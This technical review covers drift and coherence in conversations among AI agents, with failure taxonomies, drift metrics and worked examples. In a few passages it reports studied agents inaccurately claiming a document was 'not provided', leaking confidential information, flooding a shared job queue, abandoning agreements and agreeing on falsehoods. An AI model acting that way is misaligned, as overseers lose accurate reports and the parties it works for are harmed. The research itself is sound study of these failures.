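# Keeping conversations among AI agents coherent: the anchors available and how well they work

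## Why conversations between AI agents drift, and what an anchor is

A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, with instructions, a memory of what has happened and often tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers can assign several agents to one job, and the agents then coordinate largely by writing to one another in ordinary language.

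A conversation between AI agents drifts when it gradually moves away from its task, its agreed meanings, its assigned roles or the facts. This can happen without any single message looking like a mistake. An anchor is anything that pulls the conversation back towards a reference that the conversation does not change, such as a test that the finished program must pass or a person who knows what the work is for.

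### How one agent's output becomes another's input

A model carries nothing over from one message to the next except what is in its context. The context is the text the model receives each time it writes a message: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the results of earlier searches, and the conversation so far. Its size is limited, and models recall details less accurately as it fills. Developers therefore have the agent summarise the older part and continue from the summary, or keep notes in a file that it can reread. In both cases the agent's later steps depend on its own account of what happened earlier.

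A second agent adds a second way for text to change in transit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that divides a person's question into subtasks and writes a description of each, which becomes a subagent's instructions. The subagent searches the web in its own context and sends its findings back into the lead agent's context. In early versions, the lead agent wrote instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The instruction had more than one reasonable reading, and the lead agent could not steer a subagent once it had started.

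The return journey loses things too. Teaching slides from UT Austin follow a research report through two rounds of summarising. The first summary keeps the evidence, the measurements and the conclusion, and the second keeps only the conclusion. Source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first, which is awkward, because a later reader would need exactly those to find out that the conclusion was shaky. (The slides illustrate a principle for students; they do not report a measurement.)

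The extreme case is a closed loop, where agents receive only one another's output. If one agent misreads a word in its second message, the misreading stays in both agents' contexts, and later messages build on it.

### What a human partner usually supplies

People constantly misread each other, usually without serious consequences. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), explains how they manage this. Conversation depends on common ground, meaning what the parties know and know that they share, and people update it through a process called grounding. In the paper's main example, a recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not managed to ask his question until she had shown that she understood it. A contribution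 to a conversation thus has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it.

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what is at stake, because they aim for understanding "sufficient for current purposes". Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. People look for positive evidence of understanding rather than just waiting for signs of trouble. Clark and Brennan describe the three most common forms: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a next remark that fits the last one, and continued attention, which a speaker can check by watching the listener's eyes.

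Two agents exchanging finished messages can't watch each other's eyes for signs of attention. Acknowledgements take almost no effort to produce, so they are weak evidence of understanding. The remaining evidence is a fitting reply, but a fluent answer to a misread question can look very much like one. In Clark and Brennan's scheme, written exchange does have the advantage that either party can reread earlier messages, at least until someone replaces them with a summary.

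When a person talks to a model, the person does most of the work of clearing up misunderstandings. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of conversations with OpenAI models in two chat services. People sought or offered clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. People also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. Some of that gap exists because the user is the one who wants something, but in a comparison set where a human played the assistant, users asked only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the assistant. The models also produced too many acknowledgements, which gave a false impression of understanding. The logs come from older models, so the exact ratios have probably changed. In interviews for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026), 16 designers, developers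 and other practitioners likewise described having to work out for themselves what a model had misunderstood and then steer it back.

So what happens when a second model takes the person's place? Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost with 32 puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it has all the facts. They split each puzzle between two copies of the same model, so that neither half was enough, and let the copies talk. The "tax" is a subtraction:

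tax = (score of one copy with all the facts) − (score of two copies with half the facts each)

Among the eleven models, the weakest lost about half of the success they had when working alone, and the strongest also lost some. In the failed conversations, agents stated facts that appeared in neither half, did not ask for information they lacked, never combined the two halves, or accepted the partner's answer without recomputing it. These are largely failures of grounding. Adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each failure, recovered about 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to recompute the partner's answer, recovery fell to about 10%. The margins of error are wide, but the drop suggests that much of the loss comes from agents accepting each other's answers unchecked.

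Agents can also reach an agreement and then fail to act on it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over a shared pool of resources, and neither earned a reward if their combined purchases exceeded the supply. A model judge (a language model used to grade other models' messages) marked 41.7% of the rounds that exceeded the supply as involving an abandoned agreement. Sometimes the agent that had proposed the split ignored its own proposal. When the researchers showed one pairing of models each other's full project lists, the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8% of rounds, so ignorance of the partner's needs does not explain the failures.

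One possible cause is training. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) attributes similar failures to training on text-only, single-session conversations between two parties, where nothing depends on a lasting, shared physical situation. This explanation is an interpretation of the logs, and the experiment did not test it.

Even so, agents can do better by talking than by staying silent. In the bargaining game, pairs with conflicting goals achieved 63.2% of the best possible joint reward when they could talk and 18.0% when they could not.

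### Four ways for a conversation to fail

"Drift" covers failures that look quite different from one another. Suppose a charity asks two agents to write a one-page guide to a town's buses for new residents.

The agents may drift away from the task. They might start with the guide's layout, move on to layout in general, and after forty messages have written a thorough style manual for future guides without writing the guide itself. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) describes a similar case from a four-day experiment in June 2026. One agent, running a DeepSeek model, wrote a library of "protocols" for playing games, and an automated system nudged it six times because it wasn't playing any.

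The agents may lose a shared meaning. For example, they agree that the guide should list "the late buses", but one means buses after ten at night and the other means buses that often run behind schedule. Both keep using the phrase, so a reader skimming the conversation would think they still mean the same thing.

A conversation between agents may narrow into repetition. For example, agents writing a guide might finish it by the twelfth message, then spend the next thirty confirming, in nearly the same words, that it is clear and welcoming. In a subtler version, called semantic collapse, the agents keep using new words but express a shrinking range of meanings.

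Agents may also agree on something false. Suppose two agents are writing a guide, and one writes, with no source, that children under twelve travel free, when the real age limit is five. The other repeats the claim in a summary, the first reads the summary as confirmation, and the claim goes into the guide. Agents can also reach a wrong answer without inventing anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests in which four agents chose between two options. The facts they all held favoured the worse option, and the facts that identified the better one were scattered among individual agents. Groups running the best model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

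The false fare conversation stays on its subject, uses its terms consistently and ends in agreement, yet it is wrong, so stability is poor evidence that a conversation is going well. A conversation can also fail in the opposite way, when every message brings a new idea in new words and none answers the one before. An instruction to vary the discussion, meant to reduce repetition, could easily cause this second failure, and an instruction to reach consensus, meant to restore coherence, could cause the first.

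### What makes something an anchor

Three questions determine whether a proposed mechanism is an anchor and how strong it is: what reference it provides, whether the agents can alter that reference, and how departures from it are detected and corrected.

The bus company's published fare table holds the true fares, and the agents cannot edit it. But if the table is only a link in the instructions that neither agent opens, the false age limit survives, because nothing compares the guide with the table. A program that rejects the guide unless every fare in it matches a line in the table would add that comparison. A notes file is a weaker anchor because both agents can edit it. Once the wrong age limit is in the notes, rereading them reinforces the error.

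The candidates fall into six groups.

- Restated goals and roles put the original assignment back in front of each agent at intervals, partly to prevent echoing, an agent's abandonment of its own role in favour of its partner's.
- Agreed meanings fix what the important terms refer to, ideally with a check that both agents apply them to the same cases.
- A shared written record keeps decisions and evidence in a form that outlasts any one agent's context.
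- Outside sources, such as documents, measurements and software tests, give answers that do not depend on what the agents have told each other.
- Correction among agents relies on one agent to challenge another, whether it is an appointed reviewer or a passing commenter on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.
- People can compare the conversation with what they actually wanted, and stop it.

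Correction among agents fits the definition of an anchor least well. A reviewer that has read the same conversation, and perhaps runs on the same model, may have no reference of its own. Whether the reviewer works as an anchor depends on what it checks the conversation against.

### Do safeguards for one model cover several?

Developers train a model to behave well, write rules into its instructions and filter its output. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that these safeguards do not carry over to groups of agents. Each safeguard governs how one model responds to one input and assumes that a person is supervising. In a chain of agents, the response becomes the next model's input, and that model may treat it as authoritative. Deviations too small for any filter to catch can then accumulate. The false bus fare would pass any content filter because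 it is neither harmful nor forbidden. Bisconti and colleagues warn that adding a supervising agent is of limited help because it may share the biases of the agents it supervises.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the general point that a system of AI agents can behave badly even when each agent behaves well. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments of its own, relying mainly on existing literature and imagined scenarios. Anthropic's tests provide some experimental support. When 30 agents on the same model started a software project at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate working copy of the code, although the name was a sensible choice for any one of them. In another test, agents sharing a limited job queue flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117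 jobs.

This argument applies less to the many working systems that do not resemble open-ended conversation. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, which leaves little room for drift. For 74%, human evaluation is the main check on quality. The survey closed in October 2025 and agents now take on longer work, but longer runs can still stay coherent if the structure is right. Anthropic's research system keeps a strict hierarchy, in which subagents report to the lead agent and do not talk among themselves, and it outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation. Anthropic says agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as long-lived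 peers with no clear hierarchy.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions. Nobody actively intervened, though the experiment took considerable human preparation. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, and Techzine reports that it passed about 99% of an established suite of compiler tests. Anthropic's researchers were less successful when they asked groups of agents to build a text-based fantasy game. The games ran at the wrong speed for human players and had baffling interfaces, and prompts that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference. The agents writing the compiler could test it by trying to build Linux, but those writing the games had no comparable way to find out whether a person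 would enjoy them.

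## Deciding what kind of drift to measure, and measuring it

Task completion is worth recording, but it is a poor signal of drift. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain as customers and sellers. The agents reached a deal in 93% of the conversations, including many in which an agent had slipped into its partner's role.

A correct result can hide bad conduct too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. In one negotiation over a breached service contract, the vendor's agent and the client's agent both filed a settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. The vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it disclosed confidential information about what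 caused the fault. In other runs, the lead agent reported that a document was "not provided" when another agent held it and nobody had asked for it. A grader who sees only the final report can't tell these cases from ones where the document really was unavailable.

Failure to finish is just as ambiguous, since agents can stay on task, understand each other and still fail because the problem is too hard. What a developer should measure instead depends on which failures are likely and which would do harm.

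### How often each failure occurs

Several later studies build on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers collected traces (logs of what the agents wrote and did) from popular multi-agent frameworks. Expert annotators examined 150 traces and derived failure categories from them instead of starting with a list. They refined the definitions until people who labelled the same traces independently agreed closely. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to a larger collection of 1,642 traces.

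Agreement needs a careful definition here, because two people who label almost everything "no failure" will mostly agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Berkeley annotators reached 0.88.

Kappa also helps to show whether a model judge is good enough to replace people. Suppose ten conversations in a hundred contain a failure and a judge never reports one. The judge is 90% accurate, but its kappa and its recall (the share of real failures it finds) are both 0. The Berkeley judge, o1, had a milder version of this problem. With definitions alone, it was 89% accurate, but it found only 62% of the failures that people had marked, and its kappa was 0.58. Adding labelled examples to its instructions raised accuracy to 94%, recall to 77%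 and kappa to 0.77.

The study describes 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- System design covers agents that disobey the task or their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or don't know when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents covers conversations that restart or leave the task, and agents that don't ask for clarification, withhold information, ignore each other or act against their own reasoning.
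- Task verification covers agents that stop too early, or check their work too little or wrongly.

Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of the labelled failures (not of conversations). An earlier version of the study reported 36.94%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats.

Neither number is the share of failures due to drift. The most common failure under misalignment, at about 13%, is an agent whose actions don't match its reasoning, which can happen without any conversation. Derailment from the task makes up only about 7%. Repeated steps, the most common failure overall at about 16%, count as system design, and so does disobeying a role. The individual failure types are therefore a better guide to drift than the category totals.

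Later work suggests that counting uncorrected mistakes is more informative than counting all mistakes. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,211 failed debates among agents and compared them with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The large differences were in how agents handled errors: they failed to recover from or correct an error in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. The agents ran on fairly small open-weight models, so stronger ones may make fewer errors.

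The Berkeley categories also have gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to fit three observed failures into them, but the one in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint matched no single label cleanly. The categories assume, too, that the agents share a goal. For agents with different owners, Shekkizhar and colleagues drew up a separate list of 20 failures, including some that rarely arise within one team, such as leaking an owner's private information to the other side.

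### A measure for each failure

Each of the five measures below compares the conversation with something different, so each is blind to different failures.

| What may go wrong | What to measure | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the task | Divergence from a reference model | A model that has the original goal in its context |
| The agents wander or repeat themselves | Embedding distance | The opening of the conversation and the previous stretch |
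| The agents use a word in different senses | Contradiction rate | The other agent's verdicts on the same cases |
| An agent abandons its role | Role breaches found by a model judge | The written role descriptions |
| The agents agree on something false | Share of challenges answered | The challenges in the log |

The share of challenges answered is an indirect measure because it shows whether agents deal with objections, not whether their claims are true. Where a reliable source exists, checking the claims against it is better.

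### Divergence from a reference model

A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If two models receive the same text, a researcher can compare their probabilities directly. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a test model with probabilities q and a reference model with probabilities p, it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

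where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows when the test model favours tokens that the reference model makes unlikely.

Take the agents writing the bus guide. They have reached the words "children travel free until the age of", and for simplicity only two continuations are possible: "five", which is true, and "twelve". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the test model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

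0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.31 nats

If the two models swap places, the answer is about 0.23, so anyone reporting a divergence should state its direction.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) used this measure on models playing customers of a shop and an airline. At every turn they compared the model under test with GPT-4.1, which received the customer's original goal and the whole conversation so far. They call GPT-4.1 a proxy for behaviour that fits the goal, not ground truth.

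This caveat matters a good deal when agents talk to each other. Suppose one agent has already written that children travel free until twelve. The reference model receives that message too, and may also come to assign "twelve" a high probability. If both models give it 0.9, the divergence is zero even though the guide is wrong. Conversely, a test model that differs only in harmless choices of phrasing will score as if it had drifted.

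The size of the score means little outside its own experiment. Dongre and colleagues report a score of 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B in one table and 0.42 in another. Comparing the reference model with itself should show how much of a score is noise, but they report a value below 0.05 for this in one place and about 0.7 in another. The calculation also needs each model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't supply in full.

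### Distance between stretches of conversation

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine distance measures the difference in direction between two such lists, a and b:

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. |a| is the length of a. The distance is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles, which roughly means the texts are unrelated.

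Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first number reflects praise for the guide and the second reflects facts about buses. Three stretches of the conversation might look like this:

- "The guide is clear and friendly." (1, 0)
- "Our leaflet reads lucidly and warmly." (0.96, 0.28)
- "Buses to the hospital leave hourly." (0.28, 0.96)

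All three lists have length 1, so the distance between any two is 1 minus their dot product. The leaflet sentence adds five new words to the original six, yet its distance from the opening is only 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The hospital sentence also adds five new words, but its distance from the opening is 0.72. A vocabulary count rises equally at both steps, so it doesn't show the difference. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mismatch between vocabulary and meaning on a large scale, with vocabulary growing as much as 36-fold in conditions where the range of meaning shrank.

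Kong and colleagues divide a conversation into stretches of ten rounds and measure each stretch's distance from the opening and from the previous stretch. Both measures are useful because they can differ widely. If each stretch turns another ten degrees in the same direction, the cosine distance between adjacent stretches is only 0.015, but after nine turns the conversation is at right angles to its opening. If agents alternate between two topics, adjacent distances are large but there is no overall movement.

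Neither distance measures how varied the messages are within a stretch. For that, Kong and colleagues use the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a set of messages contains. Ten identical messages score 1 and ten completely unrelated ones score 10. They divide the score by the number of messages so that sets of different sizes are comparable.

A large distance isn't necessarily bad, because the distance also rises when agents make progress, such as by finishing the layout and moving on to fares. Nonsense can raise it too. When Kong and colleagues trained a model to produce more diverse output, it lapsed into repeated gibberish that differed from run to run, which increased the measured distance between runs.

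A small distance between embeddings can be worse than a large one, because it looks reassuring. "Free for children under five" and "free for children under twelve" would probably get very similar embeddings, although only one is true. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines an agent's drift as the distance between its successive outputs, and points out that agents can stabilize by converging on a shared mistake.

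Different measures can also disagree about the same conversations. When Dongre and colleagues reminded three models of the customer's goal, divergence from GPT-4.1 fell for all three, and a model judge gave all three higher marks. But semantic similarity, which should have risen, fell slightly for two of them. It is therefore safer to report each measure separately than to combine them into one score, as *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes with its Agent Stability Index, which merges twelve measures. Tool use carries a quarter of the weight in that index, so if its score fell from 1 to 0.6 while everything else held steady, the index would drop by only 0.10.

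### Contradictions on shared cases

To test whether two agents mean the same thing by a word, a developer can give both the same cases and ask whether the word applies to each. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which each agent answers yes, no or neutral. The contradiction rate is the number of cases on which one agent answers yes and the other no, divided by the number on which both answer yes or no.

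For the two senses of "late buses" in the bus guide, the developer might choose four departures. Each column gives one agent's verdicts:

| Departure | After ten at night? | Behind schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| 22:40, punctual | Yes | No |
| 14:00, often delayed | No | Yes |
| 23:10, often delayed | Yes | Yes |
| 09:00, punctual | No | No |

The agents contradict each other on two of the four cases, a rate of 50%. If the developer had tested only the 23:10 and the 09:00, the rate would have been zero. The test therefore has to include cases where the plausible meanings lead to different answers, and someone has to think of those meanings in advance.

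Neutral answers can also make the rate misleadingly low. Suppose that, out of 100 departures, at least one agent gives a definite answer on 80, both do so on 20, and they contradict each other on one of those 20. The contradiction rate is 5%, but it is based on only a quarter of the 80 cases. Schoenegger and colleagues call this fraction coverage and require a minimum level of it. Their method also assumes that agents answer the test as they would act in the conversation. Like divergence, it can't detect an error that both agents share.

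### Role breaches found by a model judge

Role breaches are hard to count automatically because a customer and a hotel clerk can use much the same words. In the echoing study, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave a GPT-4o judge the complete conversation and both role descriptions. The judge identified whether either agent had stepped out of its role, which agent it was, and the first message in which it happened. In one case, the agent meant to book a room started proposing packages like a hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted one. On average, the breaches began at turn 7.6.

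The judge and people agreed 91.1% of the time on 150 conversations, half of them flagged as breaches. Different judge models agreed with one another between 79.6% and 88.9% of the time. An even split is good for testing a judge, but breaches may be much rarer in use. If 50 of 1,000 conversations contained a breach, a judge that was right 91% of the time on conversations both with and without breaches would raise about 46 correct alarms and 86 false ones.

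Human agreement with a judge also doesn't show that the judge checks for the right errors. To test this separately, Pitre and colleagues asked annotators to describe in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates, before showing them any labels. The researchers' list of error types had a specific label for 93.4% of the errors the annotators described.

A judge that checks whether agents stay in role will miss an agent that follows its role too strictly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a subgoal taking over from the overall task, as when an agent assigned to verify answers accepts only those beyond all doubt. The verifier stays in role but keeps the team from finishing. The judge may also report breaches where there are none. In simulated medical consultations, it can mistake a patient sharing knowledge with a doctor for one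 taking over the doctor's role.

### Challenges that get an answer

Agents that agree on something false may do well on all of these measures, but their responses to doubt can still reveal the problem. The measure here is the share of challenges that are answered. A challenge is a message that questions or disputes an earlier statement, and it counts as answered if the speaker returns to the statement to clarify, correct or support it, which is called repair.

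The judge or annotator needs written instructions that distinguish an answer from a mere reply. If one agent asks where the age limit of twelve comes from, a line from the fare table or a correction would be an answer, but "Good point, accuracy matters!" would only be a reply.

The nearest large-scale evidence comes from Pitre and colleagues, who tracked agents that began a debate with the right answer but were in the minority. These agents failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. In the same study, groups that agreed too early were more likely to ignore a later correction.

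The share can't be calculated if no agent challenges anything, which may be common. In their study of agents with different owners, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents also noticed problems without pursuing them. One shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock contradicted a warehouse list showing available units, but abandoned the purchase anyway. Any report of the share should therefore include the number of challenges. A developer can also plant a few known errors in the starting material to ensure there is something to challenge.

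Some warning signs don't require reading the messages. Pitre and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict premature agreement one round ahead from patterns such as disagreement, changed answers and stated confidence. It gave warning in 69% of the debates where premature agreement occurred, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A language model acting as judge scored 46% on both measures.

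### Setting up the measurement

The same procedure works for any of these measures.

1. Fix the reference before the run. Write down the task, the roles, the test cases for important terms and what will count as a breach. Someone who chooses the reference after reading the log can easily pick one that the conversation happens to meet. If the client changes the task halfway through, record the change and compare later messages with the new version.

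2. Log every message, together with each agent's instructions, its tool results and any summary that replaced earlier text. When an agent claimed to have no access to a document, Shekkizhar and colleagues could check the claim because they had a record of what was on that agent's machine.

3. Sample by stage of conversation, taking stretches from the beginning, middle and end. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the first round had more individual reasoning errors, the second had more faulty agreement, and later rounds had more failures to recover. A check of opening messages would miss most role breaches, and an average over the whole conversation would dilute a collapse at the end.

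4. Check the judge against human labels. Include conversations that the judge passed as well as ones it flagged, and hide both its verdict and the final outcome from the annotators. Report recall and kappa along with accuracy, and repeat the check whenever the judge's model or instructions change. The number of labels needed, and the correction for the judge's remaining errors, depend on how small a difference the test has to detect.

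5. Run a baseline without anchors, using the same task, models and length of conversation, and repeat it several times. A divergence of 0.3 means nothing until there is an unanchored run to set beside it. A single agent with all the information makes a useful second baseline, because if it drifts just as far, the conversation between agents is probably not the cause.

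## Whether drift levels off without outside input

If drift levels off without anchors, a developer can find that level in a trial run and decide whether it is tolerable, but if drift keeps growing, any conversation that runs long enough will need an anchor.

### A resting level for drift

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift levels off. They measured how far models diverged from GPT-4.1 in two settings. The first was the shop and airline conversations, which lasted about ten turns. In the second, models rewrote a passage for eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. Each of these turns included an instruction that conflicted with those rules, such as a request for a personal anecdote. Divergence did not climb steadily in either setting.

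To explain this, they propose a recurrence, a rule that gives each turn's divergence in terms of the previous turn's:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

D(t) is the divergence at turn t, and g is the systematic push, which depends on how far the model has already drifted. η is random variation, at most ε in either direction, and δ is the correction from a reminder of the goal. If g is positive at low divergence and negative at high divergence, there is a resting level in between where g is zero.

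Dongre and colleagues estimated this level by fitting a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next:

average change = a + b × D

If the slope b is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise. The line crosses zero at D = −a/b, the estimated resting level.

Suppose the average change in divergence per turn is a + b × divergence, where a is 10.2 and b is −0.5. The average change is then 10.2 − 5 = +5.2 at a divergence of 10, 10.2 − 15 = −4.8 at 30, and zero at 20.4. If reminders take a further 1.4 off the divergence every turn, a drops to 8.8 and the resting level drops to 8.8/0.5 = 17.6. Dongre and colleagues estimated these resting levels for Llama 3.1 8B, 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them, but the values of a and b here were chosen for the example.

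In this model, the effect of a single reminder fades. With a slope of −0.5, half of any departure from the resting level disappears each turn, including one in the right direction. A one-off correction of 1.4 shrinks to 0.7 after one turn and to less than 0.1 after four.

### A bound that stays positive

Dongre and colleagues also give a bound on the distance between the divergence and its resting level D*:

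|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average correction. The bound fails when δ̄ is larger than the noise, ε, which is the condition under which they expect reminders to work. The last term is then negative, and because the first term shrinks towards zero, the formula eventually gives a negative distance.

The problem goes away if the distance is measured from the level that applies while the reminders continue. Assume the straight-line push and the same correction δ every turn. The new resting level is

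L = (a − δ)/(−b)

Subtracting L from both sides of the recurrence leaves

D(t+1) − L = (1 + b) × (D(t) − L) + η(t)

Write λ for the size of 1 + b, ignoring its sign, and suppose it is less than 1. Each turn multiplies the old distance by λ and adds at most ε of noise. Over t turns the noise adds up to at most ε × (1 + λ + λ² + …), which is less than ε/(1 − λ). Therefore

|D(t) − L| ≤ λ^t × |D(0) − L| + ε/(1 − λ)

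Neither term can be negative. The correction now appears only in L, so reminders change the level, and noise determines the width of the band around it.

In the example λ is 0.5, so if the noise is at most 1 per turn, the band extends 2 above and below the level, from 18.4 to 22.4 without reminders and from 15.6 to 19.6 with them. The bands overlap, so a reading of 19 could come from either condition. Someone testing reminders would have to compare averages over many turns or many runs.

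### How much the estimates show

Dongre and colleagues fitted slopes much steeper than −0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was −1.43 without reminders and −2.44 with them. At −2.44, the multiplier 1 + b is −1.44, so a reading one unit above the level is followed, on average, by a reading 1.44 units below it and then by one about 2.07 units above it. If the fitted line is taken literally, the swings would grow every turn and the conversation would never settle at 17.6.

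Three of the six fitted slopes, for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, lie within 0.05 of −1. Throws of a die produce that slope too. The average throw is 3.5, so the throw after a six is on average 2.5 lower, and the throw after a one is on average 2.5 higher, even though one throw doesn't affect the next. Slopes near −1 are therefore consistent with divergence that varies at random around a constant average. Such divergence would not build up over the run, but these slopes are not evidence that a conversation recovers after something has pushed it off course.

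An eight-turn run also has only seven changes to fit a line to, and in a series that short, even a quantity that changes at random, with nothing pulling it back, tends to give a negative slope. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents now do far longer jobs.

With reminders, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The plain averages from the shop and airline conversations are better evidence. In those conversations, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns lowered divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models, and a model judge's average score rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

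Both settings included outside input. The rewriting models received a new instruction at every turn, and the simulated customers talked to an agent that could look things up in a shop's or airline's records.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues ran a real closed loop for much longer. They put three copies of one model in a conversation with no task, roles or reward, and told each copy that it existed in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". Each agent had the recent messages in its context and could retrieve older ones from a long-term memory, which held only the agents' own history. The researchers did three runs with each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and each run lasted 1,000 rounds.

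The conversations moved away from their openings at first and then largely stopped. Over the second half, the last 500 rounds, their average cosine distance from the first ten rounds was 0.19 and grew by only about 0.001 per hundred rounds, which is statistically indistinguishable from no growth. This is far better evidence that the movement leveled off than eight turns can give.

The range of meanings also narrowed, though "collapse" overstates the change. The Vendi Score, divided by the number of text samples, fell from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. A separate analysis that grouped words into topics without embeddings showed a clearer decline, with the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch falling from 2.4 in the first hundred rounds to 1.6 in the last hundred.

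Meanwhile, the vocabulary kept growing, and by round 500 the agents had used an average of 3,572 different words. But longer texts use more different words anyway, and Kong and colleagues calculated that drawing words at random, with the same overall frequencies, would have produced 3,382. Most of the growth is therefore weak evidence that the agents had anything new to discuss.

### The comparison with people

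Kong and colleagues compared human replies to six questions on the AskReddit forum with conversations among three agents on the same questions, using 20,000 tokens of each. The human threads moved further from their opening, with an average distance of 0.51 against 0.37 for the agents, and were more diverse, with a normalised Vendi Score of 0.56 against 0.25.

Popular threads have many more than three contributors, which could explain some of the gap. A statistical adjustment for the number of contributors reduced the difference in distance only from 0.14 to 0.13, and the difference in Vendi Score from 0.31 to 0.23. But the adjustment can't correct for the fact that people on AskReddit often answer the question without reading the other answers, whereas the agents receive one another's messages. A long private conversation among three people would be a fairer comparison.

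Much of the gap between human and model conversations was also there from the start. In a larger comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, the second message was at a distance of 0.69 from the first for humans and 0.28 for models. By message 92, the distances were 0.75 and 0.46. The models had moved further since their second message than the people had, but they started much lower. Differences in message length explain part of the gap, but not most of it. The models' main limitation in this comparison is that their range is small throughout, and it also narrows somewhat further.

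### Thirteen interventions

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen ways of widening the conversations, mostly in runs of 200 rounds. Distances in the table are measured from the opening of the same run.

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Temperature, the randomness of word choice, from 0 to 2 | Middle settings generally moved furthest; at 2 the text broke into fragments |
| Maximum message length, 200 or 1,500 tokens | No reliable gain |
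| Word choice, with a penalty for resembling recent messages | Average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.11 |
| Long-term memory, removed | More new words, narrower meaning |
| Retrieval from memory, made more varied | No reliable gain |
| Prompts, including personas, roles and a ban on repetition | Gains for some models, none consistent |
| Three different models in one conversation | No reliable gain |
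| Models with weakened safety training | Collapse persisted |
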